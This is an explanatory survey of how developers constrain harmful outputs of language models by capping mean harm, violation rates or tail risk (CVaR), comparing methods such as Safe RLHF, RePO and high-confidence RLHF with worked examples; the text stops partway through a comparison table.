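# Limiting harm from generative models on average, by probability and in the tail

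## Harm scores and three ways to limit them

A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Most of these models sample their outputs at random, so a chatbot that receives the same question twice can give one harmless answer and one harmful one. Limiting harm therefore means limiting some feature of the distribution of possible outputs. Developers usually start by giving each output a harm score, which is higher for worse outputs. They can then cap the average score, how often the score exceeds a threshold, or the average score among the worst outputs. These caps allow quite different models, and researchers who train and test language models disagree about which one to use.

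Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write a language model as a policy π, which assigns to every prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible outputs y. The model generates an output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens already written. Prompts also have a distribution, D, which is the mix of requests that users send or that a tester puts into a test set. The harm score H is a random number because it depends on a prompt drawn from D and an output drawn from the model.

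### Where the scores come from

The crudest scores are yes/no labels. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that many studies decide whether an answer is harmful by searching it for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry". A trained classifier does better. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies how a cost-saving method for running large models affects their safety, used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the answers to 472 requests and reported the share labelled harmful. Two people who labelled 587 answers without knowing the experimental condition agreed on 97.3% of them, so humans seem able to answer the yes/no question consistently.

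A classifier's label often comes from a probability. The moderation platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the guard model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token of its verdict, rescales them to add up to one, and flags the output if the "unsafe" probability reaches a chosen threshold. That probability could serve as H, but it measures how confident the classifier is rather than how severe the harm is. A mild insult that the classifier is certain is unsafe would score higher than a dangerous recipe that it is unsure about. The confidence can also be unreliable. In the tests of *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard classifiers, but their probabilities matched their actual error rates less closely than was the case for the paper's own model.

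Graded judges are meant to measure severity. A second language model reads the request and the answer and rates them against a rubric, on a scale of 1 to 10 in some studies and in five levels in others. With the rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how to combine these ratings into one score. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, and the score is set to 0 if the model refused. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

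Yang and colleagues tested nearly 20 existing metrics and judges on whether they rank harmful answers above harmless ones. The best reached 0.823 out of 1. Two old measures of overlap with a reference text, ROUGE and METEOR, beat the language-model judges, which tended to overrate the harm of answers that agree to help but contain nothing usable. This error is a problem for anyone trying to limit the worst outputs, because the overrated answers are counted among them.

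The third source is a cost model, which most training work relies on. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then say which of two answers to the same prompt was more harmful. The researchers fitted a function C(x, y) so that the probability of people judging answer y more harmful than answer y′ is σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The researchers therefore added terms to the fitting objective that use the safe/unsafe marks to push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a very safe answer can score well below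 zero.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) left out those extra terms and trained on comparisons alone. Comparisons alone don't set zero as the line between safe and unsafe, which matters if the limit is an average cost of at most zero. Negative scores can also offset positive ones in an average. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that cost −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

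A harm score can be computed without sampling an output. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) start from a fixed list of prompts x with good, safe answers y, and measure how much less likely the model has become to give each answer: H = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x), where π₀ is the model before training. A positive score means training has made the safe answer less probable, but the score does not measure what the model would write instead.

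### Training near a reference model

The limits in the coming sections mostly enter through fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function r(x, y) to people's preferences about helpfulness and then look for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model, the model before this training step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a model that chases a learned reward without restraint tends to lose quality as text. Du and colleagues give the exact optimum:

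π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Training, in this idealised picture, reweights the reference model's outputs. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against that other answer grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. An output that π₀ never produces stays at probability zero, and one that π₀ produces rarely becomes rarer still if its reward is low, without vanishing.

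A safety limit adds a condition to this maximisation. Dai and colleagues started with the strictest condition, that every output the model can give to every prompt must have a cost of at most zero. A language model assigns some positive probability to almost any string of tokens, so this condition is almost impossible to meet, and they replaced it with a limit on the expected cost. Peng and colleagues kept the strict condition as the goal and approached it by penalising only positive costs. Everyone else in this literature has to choose a statistic of H to limit.

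### The three limits

An **expected constraint** caps the average:

E[H] ≤ μ.

A **chance constraint** caps the violation rate, which is the probability that the score exceeds a severity threshold τ:

P(H > τ) ≤ α.

In their main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab chose τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, so at most one in twenty safety examples may degrade by more than 0.1.

The tail-risk constraint needs a quantile first. The value at risk, VaR_α(H), is the smallest score h for which P(H > h) ≤ α: at most a share α of outputs score higher. Banks have long used it to describe portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, complained that it answers an odd question, namely what the smallest loss is among the worst cases, and that it is indifferent to how bad the losses beyond that point are. The natural question, they argued, is what one loses on average in those cases. Their answer, the expected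 shortfall, is what the machine-learning literature mostly calls conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A **tail-risk constraint** in its commonest form caps it:

CVaR_α(H) ≤ c, where CVaR_α(H) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_p(H) dp.

The integral averages the quantiles over the worst share α. To estimate it from a sample, sort the scores and average the top α of them; with 10,000 outputs and α = 1%, that means the worst 100. (Acerbi and Tasche count profits, so their bad tail is the lower one, and several RLHF papers do the same with rewards. The formulas here are turned round so that high is bad.)

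The integral gives the same result as the simpler recipe "average everything at or above the value at risk" when scores vary smoothly. The two can differ when many outputs share one score, which happens often with harm scores because most outputs of a reasonably safe model score exactly zero.

When each output is scored 0 or 1, the three limits are nearly equivalent. If a share p of outputs scores 1, the mean is p, and so is the violation rate for any τ with 0 ≤ τ < 1. The CVaR is p/α as long as p ≤ α. All three limits then constrain p and differ only in scale. They can differ in substance only when the score can take more than two values.

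### Five models compared

Suppose a judge scores outputs from 0 to 100, and let τ = 50 and α = 1%. A rude remark might score 10, and working instructions for a serious crime might score 100. Outputs not mentioned in the second column score 0.

| Model | Harmful outputs | Mean | Violation rate | CVaR of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | score 10 on 10% of outputs | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | score 100 on 1% | 1 | 1% | 100 |
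| C | score 60 on 0.9% | 0.54 | 0.9% | 54 |
| D | score 100 on 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.9% | 90 |
| E | score 100 on 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Models A and B both have a mean harm score of 1, although A is rude in 10% of its answers and never worse than rude, while B gives criminal instructions in 1%. The violation rate distinguishes A from B but not C from D, whose outputs cross the threshold equally often but score 60 for C and 100 for D when they do. CVaR distinguishes all four models.

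Model C also shows why CVaR needs a careful definition. Only 0.9% of its outputs score 60, so the worst 1% contains those and a further 0.1% that score zero, and the average is 54. Because C's value at risk is 0, averaging all scores at or above the value at risk would include every output and give 0.54, the plain mean.

Limits of μ = 1 on the mean and α = 1% on the violation rate would each admit all five models, though B only just. A CVaR limit of 50 would exclude B, C and D but easily admit E, which produces the worst possible output once in 100,000 times. Averaging over a tail a thousand times wider gives E a CVaR of 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for model A, which is merely rude. Yet a service that returned a million of E's outputs a day would return about ten of the worst possible ones. Narrowing the tail to α = 0.001% raises E's CVaR to 100, but B and D also score 100 at that setting,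 so the measure no longer distinguishes a failure in every hundred outputs from one in every hundred thousand.

Negative scores can lower the mean without changing the violation rate or CVaR. For example, if a cost model scored B's harmless answers −5 instead of 0, B's mean would drop from 1 to −3.95.

### What is random, and whose tail it is

The expression P(H > τ) leaves open what the probability ranges over. Entesari and Fazlyab's ranges over prompts only, because each prompt comes with a fixed answer. The same holds for the harmful share in *SafeStart*, which used greedy decoding: the model always takes its most probable next token, so each prompt has a single answer. (Almost, at least. Calculations on graphics chips are not perfectly reproducible, and rerunning an unchanged model shifted its harmful share by up to 2.75 percentage points.)

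Alternatively, the prompt can stay fixed while the outputs vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a single query as the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. The paper tests several models on 313 harmful requests and counts an answer as harmful if a StrongREJECT judge gives it at least 0.75 out of 1. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. The second figure shows how much a test with one answer per prompt can miss, though it is not a violation rate, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count.

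The third source of randomness is the data on which developers train or check the model. The procedure in the 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it will not return a model whose expected cost is above the limit. If there is too little evidence, it returns no model. This guarantee limits average cost, so it is not a chance constraint, and model B would satisfy it whenever a mean of 1 is acceptable. Here, δ bounds the probability that unrepresentative data lead the procedure to return a model whose average cost exceeds the limit.

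One requirement can involve both kinds of probability. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for choosing a chatbot's standing instructions, gives the example of an organisation that wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. In the notation used here, τ is the toxicity threshold, 0.05, and α is the maximum share of answers allowed to reach or exceed it, 7.5%. The remaining probability, δ, is the 5% chance that the validation sample was unrepresentative and the assurance is wrong.

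CVaR also requires a choice between a pooled tail and a per-prompt tail. A pooled tail is the worst share of all outputs to all prompts. A per-prompt tail is the worst share of the answers to one prompt, and the resulting CVaRs are usually averaged over prompts. In one version of model B, every prompt has a 1% chance of drawing an answer that scores 100. In another, one prompt in a hundred always draws such an answer and the other ninety-nine never do. The pooled CVaR at α = 1% is 100 for both versions. The averaged per-prompt CVaR is 100 for the first version and 1 for the second, where one prompt in a hundred contributes 100 and the rest contribute nothing. The averaged CVaR can never exceed the pooled one, because the pooled tail contains the worst outputs regardless of prompt, whereas the per-prompt tails include the same share of answers from every prompt. The choice doesn't affect the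 mean or the violation rate, because averaging their per-prompt values gives the pooled value.

Papers do not always distinguish a tail pooled across prompts from a separate tail for each prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, define the cost as a random variable over prompts and outputs jointly, which makes their tail a pooled one. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also use a pooled tail in practice. Their method draws a batch of prompts, generates one completion for each, and eventually trains only on the completions with the lowest reward in the batch. Hard prompts fill most of such a tail, as the researchers intended. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, restate the same method's objective as a CVaR for each prompt, averaged over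 prompts, and build their own method on that version. The two objectives differ by a factor of a hundred on the second variant of model B.

The better choice of tail depends on where the danger lies. The pooled tail picks out prompts that reliably go wrong. The averaged per-prompt tail gives weight to rare bad answers to ordinary questions, but it can hide a small group of prompts that the model always answers harmfully. Only a separate limit for each prompt would rule out such a group. All the pooled measures also depend on D. A model that answers 10% of harmful requests harmfully, and everything else safely, has a violation rate of 10% on a test set of only harmful requests. If such requests are one in a thousand of real users' prompts, its violation rate in use is 0.01%.

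## Limiting average harm

Most safety training of language models uses the expected constraint, E[H] ≤ μ, partly because it is mathematically convenient. The constraint also makes sense if harms add up, so that ten outputs scoring 10 do as much damage as one scoring 100. The expected total harm from N outputs is then N · E[H], whatever the shape of the distribution and whether or not the outputs are independent. A company responsible for the total harm from a million answers a day can therefore limit the expected total by limiting the mean.

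That sum also includes rare outputs. Over a million outputs, the criminal instructions from model E in the table above add up to about 1,000 points of harm, and model A's rude remarks add up to 1,000,000. Anyone who thinks E is the worse model can keep the mean and change the scores. If the instructions scored 100,000 instead of 100, A and E would tie. A defender of the expected constraint can therefore answer many complaints that it neglects disasters by saying that H was badly scaled.

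This defence needs scores that measure damage, and the scores in use mostly don't. A judge's scale stops at 1 or 10, however severe the harm. A cost model fitted to comparisons gives scores in log-odds. A gap of 5 means that about 99% of people would call one answer more harmful than the other, but it doesn't measure how much more harm that answer does. Some harms also aren't additive. The first leak of a working weapon recipe probably does more damage than a second leak of the same recipe.

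### Why the mean is easy to train on

Written out, the mean is

E[H] = Σₓ D(x) Σ_y π(y | x) · H(x, y),

which is linear in the model's output probabilities. If half of all requests go to one model and half to another, the mean harm is the average of the two means. The violation rate has the same property, because it is the mean of a yes/no score, but CVaR lacks it. Mix a model that scores 100 on 2% of its outputs with one that always scores 0, and the CVaR at α = 1% is 100, not 50.

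The gradient of average harm also has a simple form, E[H(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)], so a trainer can sample an output, score it, and adjust the model's parameters to make that output less likely in proportion to its score. In a batch of 100 outputs, all of them contribute to the gradient estimate, whereas an estimate for the worst 1% would use only one.

Linearity also lets researchers use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The function to work with is

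L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[H] − μ),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of average harm. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λH in place of r, so the best model reweights π₀ by the factor exp((r − λH)/β). The remaining task is to find the right λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the condition under which this recovers the solution of the constrained problem: some model must have a mean strictly below μ. This is called Slater's condition, and Du and colleagues consider it reasonable because a model can always refuse harmful questions. At the solution, either the limit doesn't bind and λ is zero, or the mean sits exactly at μ.

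These results hold when the optimisation ranges over all possible output distributions. In practice, trainers adjust the weights of a neural network, and Du and colleagues note that this can make the problem non-convex.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues were the first to apply this method to RLHF, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the two questions made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

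The helpfulness rankings train the reward model r, and the cost model described earlier supplies H. Training then alternates between two updates. In the first, the language model answers a batch of prompts, both models score the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with a high r − λH. (The researchers divide this by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't also make the steps large.) The second update changes the multiplier:

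ln λ ← ln λ + η · λ · (H̄ − μ),

where H̄ is a running average of recent costs and η is a step size. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the average drops below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness regains weight. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive.

The team ran three rounds. Before the second and third, people attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. The limit was μ = 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. They also found the final model much more helpful.

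Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below put too little emphasis on safety, weights of 5 and above reduced helpfulness, and even 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. In theory, though, a fixed weight equal to the optimal λ should lead to the same model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the right weight is hard to guess than that no fixed weight would work.

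### Cheaper ways to meet the same limit

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF's alternating scheme to models that take images as well as text. Most other successors have tried to reduce the compute Safe RLHF needs, which is high because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

The factor exp((r − λH)/β) in the solution is a product of a helpfulness part and a safety part, so a developer can train for helpfulness first and then use the result as the reference model for a second, safety-only step. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) bases a method, SACPO, on this and shows that the order of the steps doesn't matter. However, Du and colleagues point out that the developer must know the optimal multiplier beforehand.

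Their own method, primal-dual DPO, starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works by running the RLHF solution backwards. If π is the optimal model for some reward, that reward equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Du and colleagues first train a helpful model π_r in this way. They then write the cost as

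H = (β/λ) · [log(π_r/π₀) − log(π/π₀)] + a term for the prompt,

and fit a second model π to the harmlessness comparisons. That leaves two models to train instead of three.

The paper proves that, with enough data, both the loss in reward and the amount by which the mean exceeds the limit shrink towards zero as the rounds of training increase. The proof covers a model drawn at random from all the rounds and restricts the models that training may consider. The versions in the experiments drop that restriction, and most also fix λ at a value from 1 to 4. As scored by a reward model and a cost model, the method beat every other model tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, but the final Safe RLHF model did better on the safety prompts that accompany Safe RLHF.

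A version with a moving multiplier started from the λ = 2 model and needed only 20 more training steps, which took less than an hour. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the limit and then fell, as intended. But the result depended heavily on the exact limit, μ. Loosening it from 1.4 to 1.6 raised the mean cost on the test prompts from −2.5 to 5.6. The researchers trained with one cost model and tested with another, so a limit chosen on the first was a poor guide to the mean on the second.

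LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 paper, limits mean harm without further training the language model. It samples several answers from the model for each of a small set of prompts and scores them for reward and harm. Reweighting these samples gives an estimate of the mean harm at any λ, without running a new model. The mean never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit. A decoding method then scores answers by r − λH. The simplest such method, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

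In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, multipliers below the calibrated value (0.6 for Llama) broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Best-of-N outperformed the other decoding methods, but Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that calibration helps comes only from models in the same family as those that define the limit.

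LARA's link to the expected constraint holds only for methods that choose among complete answers. The calibrated λ is a rule of thumb when applied token by token. The paper also bounds the calibration error, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. With scores between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β = 0.1, one factor in the bound exceeds 10¹⁷, so developers can't use the bound to work out how many samples are enough.

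### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

The main objection to all these methods is that negative scores can offset positive ones, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. The Lagrangian method tends to produce cases like their pair of answers scored −10 and +5, although that particular pair could be an accident of one dataset. Once the average is below the limit, λ shrinks and training shifts back toward helpfulness, however many unsafe answers remain.

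To test this, the researchers started with a model whose average harm score was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it to keep that average under the limit made it no safer.

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) replaces each answer's cost H with H⁺ = max(H, 0), so negative costs become zero, and then tries to reduce the average, E[H⁺]. A very safe answer now counts the same as a barely safe one, and E[H⁺] is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer. Because E[H⁺] can't be negative, Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers doesn't apply. RePO instead uses a penalty weight that grows with each batch's average violation and never falls, up to a fixed cap. In each batch, it trains the model on the helpfulness reward alone for safe answers, and on a weighted mix of reward and cost for unsafe ones.

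Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to largely different prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
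| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Its mean cost is far below zero, yet the same cost model rates 23% of its answers unsafe. A stricter limit such as μ = −3 would not have helped, because the model already met it. RePO has the highest share of safe answers in every comparison and was slightly more helpful than the starting models. Its training used the cost model that produced two of the columns, so GPT-4's ratings are the more independent check. GPT-4 still rated 28% and 31% of RePO's answers unsafe.

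Clipping stops negative scores from offsetting positive ones, but the penalty still averages the positive scores. Models A and B from the earlier table have no negative scores, so both still have a mean of 1 after clipping, and RePO penalizes one model's frequent rudeness as much as the other's occasional criminal instructions. RePO also caps the penalty weight, so a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer, even though the original constraint banned unsafe answers.

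Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only violations, but they clip after averaging. Their training maximises

E[r] − λ · max(E[H] − μ, 0)

with a fixed λ, plus the usual KL penalty. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the mean within any chosen distance ε of the limit. The reasoning is short. A model that meets the limit pays no penalty, so a model that breaks it can win only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. If average rewards can differ by at most R, then λ = R/ε is enough. This removes the need to adjust a multiplier, but the pair of answers costing −10 and +5 would still incur no penalty. The paper states plainly that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

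Its other change does more about compensation. Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Nothing can then score far below zero, although under a limit of 0.1 nine answers scoring 0 would still make room for one scoring 1. (On a score that is never negative, a limit on the mean also limits the frequency of high scores, through Markov's inequality.)

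The paper argues that zero in the Safe RLHF cost model does not correctly separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safe/unsafe labels, and the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero when the other answers are safer. In one of the paper's examples, the model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. If such errors are common, clipping the cost at zero is also flawed, because it penalises harmless answers.

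Both models answered 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. The new classifier judged 106 of the new model's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the new model had been trained against that classifier. Human judges who compared answers to 1,172 prompts preferred the new model on harmlessness by a smaller margin, with a win rate of 59% over Safe RLHF. The cost model and the penalty changed together, so neither result isolates the effect of the penalty.

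### High confidence in an average

None of the methods so far checks whether the finished model meets its limit on fresh data. High-confidence RLHF, from the 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, adds such a check. It splits the prompts into two sets. The first serves to train a candidate model, and the second is kept back for a safety test. The test samples the candidate's answers to m unseen prompts, scores them, and computes an upper bound on the mean from Student's t-distribution:

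U = H̄ + t · s/√m,

where H̄ is the sample average, s the standard deviation and t the quantile for confidence 1 − δ. If U ≤ μ, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

The test needs held-out data because training selects a model that does well on the training prompts, so its scores on those prompts overstate how well it does on new ones. A model that only just met the limit in training would also often fail the test. Training therefore applies a stricter condition, that the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must meet the limit, and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF.

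The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and μ = 0, and checked each result on a large separate dataset. The procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. However, every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad model. Thirty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence).

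A second experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12, with 4,000 prompts kept for the test. In a single run at each limit, high-confidence RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed those at −9 and −12. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 other prompts, the high-confidence model won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness, and won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which will fail if people learn new ways to phrase harmful requests. It also treats the sample average as normally distributed. This approximation is reasonable for large samples but poor when nearly all the harm comes from very rare outputs. For scores with known bounds, the paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume normality.

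Even when these assumptions hold, the bound limits only mean harm, and 1 − δ is a probability over the data used for training and testing. Suppose 1% of model B's 4,000 test answers score 100 and the rest score 0. The average is 1, the standard deviation is about 10, and at δ = 0.1 the upper bound is about 1.2. B therefore passes a limit of 1.25, even though one answer in a hundred contains criminal instructions. Model A has the same average but a standard deviation of only 3, so its bound is lower, about 1.06. This difference comes from the allowance for sampling error, so it shrinks as the test set grows and both bounds approach 1.

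## Limiting how often harm exceeds a threshold

A chance constraint, P(H > τ) ≤ α, limits how often harm exceeds τ, and people can count those violations. If a service gives a million answers a day and α is 0.01%, at most 100 of them will be violations on average. An engineer can compare that rate with the failure rates of other components, and a regulator can write it into a rule. They could hardly interpret a limit of 1.3 on the mean harm score without knowing the scale.

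A chance constraint also requires less of the score than an expected constraint, which makes sense only if scores measure damage, and most don't. A chance constraint needs only a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and the *SafeStart* labellers made that distinction consistently. An answer above the threshold counts the same whether it scores 60 or 600, and very safe answers can't offset harmful ones.

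A limit on the mean can guarantee the same violation rate only if it is very strict. For scores that are never negative, Markov's inequality shows that a mean of at most ατ is enough. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a looser limit is not enough, using a distribution in which a share α of outputs score just above τ and the rest score zero. With τ = 50 and α = 1%, the mean would have to be at most 0.5. Model A from the earlier table would be excluded because its mean is 1, even though none of its outputs scores above 10.

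### From heating oil to harmful answers

Charnes and Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It came from work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall that the first model treated the problem as a game against nature and planned for the worst case. They gave this up because it credited the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters would make that impossible, and the company had already run short several times. The planners therefore wanted a schedule that would almost always meet demand.

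A ban on every harmful output runs into the same difficulty, which is why Dai and colleagues abandoned it. The reason for dropping the malevolent opponent applies less well to generative models, because some users, unlike the weather a supplier faces, search for prompts that produce harmful answers.

Charnes and colleagues also distinguish individual chance constraints, one for each requirement, from a joint constraint on meeting all the requirements at once. If each of Safe RLHF's 14 categories of harm allowed 1% of answers to exceed its harm threshold, up to 14% of answers could exceed the threshold in at least one category. A joint limit of 1% would cap that total at 1%.

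*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) studies controllers, such as those of robots, that must stay in a safe region at every step. One way to enforce this is to limit the expected share of unsafe steps. If that share is at most α/n over n steps, the probability of any unsafe step is at most α. For a chatbot that gives 20 answers per conversation, guaranteeing this way that 99% of conversations contain no violations would require a violation rate of at most 0.05% per answer. This can be far stricter than necessary, because if every answer in the bad conversations is bad, a rate of 1% per answer would be enough.

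### Why training is difficult

If the harm scores come from a fixed list of examples, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's work, each score H_i depends only on the model's weights. The violation rate is the share of examples with H_i > τ. This rate jumps when an example crosses the threshold, but a tiny change to the weights usually moves no example across. The rate then stays the same and its gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which direction to change the weights.

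This problem is specific to fixed examples. When the model samples its own outputs, the violation rate has a gradient:

∇P(H > τ) = E[1{H > τ} · ∇log π(y | x)],

where 1{H > τ} is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the gradient of mean harm with a yes/no score in place of H, so Safe RLHF's training method would work with a chance constraint. The difficulty is then a shortage of violations. At a violation rate of 1%, only about one answer in a batch of 100 contributes to the estimate, and the number falls further as training succeeds. Chen and colleagues derived a gradient for their harder problem, where one event depends on every step, and then a second version with less sampling noise.

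Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe two further obstacles. Often the only way to check a chance constraint is to simulate, which takes a lot of computation when α is small. The set of permitted solutions may also be non-convex, so a point halfway between two permitted solutions may not be permitted. Take a model with a single weight w and two safety examples, one acceptable when w ≤ −1 and the other when w ≥ 1. If half the examples may fail, then w = −1 and w = 1 are both allowed, but at w = 0 both examples fail. An optimiser that starts on one side can miss a better solution on the other. Non-convexity matters less in a neural network than in planning oil deliveries, because limits on the mean are usually non-convex in the network's weights too.

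### Replacing the jump with a smooth bound

The standard remedy is to replace the yes/no violation with a function φ that is never smaller than it. Write z = H − τ for the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. If φ(z) ≥ 1 whenever z > 0, and φ is never negative, then

P(H > τ) ≤ E[φ(H − τ)].

Keeping the right-hand side at or below α is therefore sufficient to satisfy the chance constraint, though not necessary. Two common choices are

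- the ramp, φ(z) = max(1 + kz, 0), and
- the exponential, φ(z) = exp(kz),

where k > 0 sets the steepness. The ramp has a kink, but it still gives a usable gradient. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that it is the tightest choice among convex functions that never decrease and equal 1 at z = 0. Such a function lies on or above its tangent at zero, which is a line 1 + kz, and it can't be negative, so it can't fall below the ramp with that slope. (With the best k, the ramp condition is the same as CVaR_α(H) ≤ τ.)

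The exponential leads to a different risk measure. Start from the condition

E[exp(k(H − τ))] ≤ α.

Since τ is a constant, the left-hand side is exp(−kτ) · E[exp(kH)]. Taking logarithms, dividing by k and moving τ to the right gives

(1/k) · log E[exp(kH)] ≤ τ − (1/k) · log(1/α).

The left-hand side is the **entropic risk** of H. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) explains that entropic risk approaches the mean as k shrinks to zero and behaves more like a maximum as k grows. The chance constraint has become a limit on entropic risk, set some distance below τ.

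The table applies both bounds to the five models from earlier, with τ = 50. It uses the k that gives the lowest bound for each model, except in the last column, where k is fixed at 0.1.

| Model | Violation rate | Ramp bound | Exponential bound | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 on 10% of outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B: 100 on 1% | 1% | 2% | 19.9% | 54.0 |
| C: 60 on 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.08% | 3.1% | 15.3 |
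| D: 100 on 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 18.9% | 52.9 |
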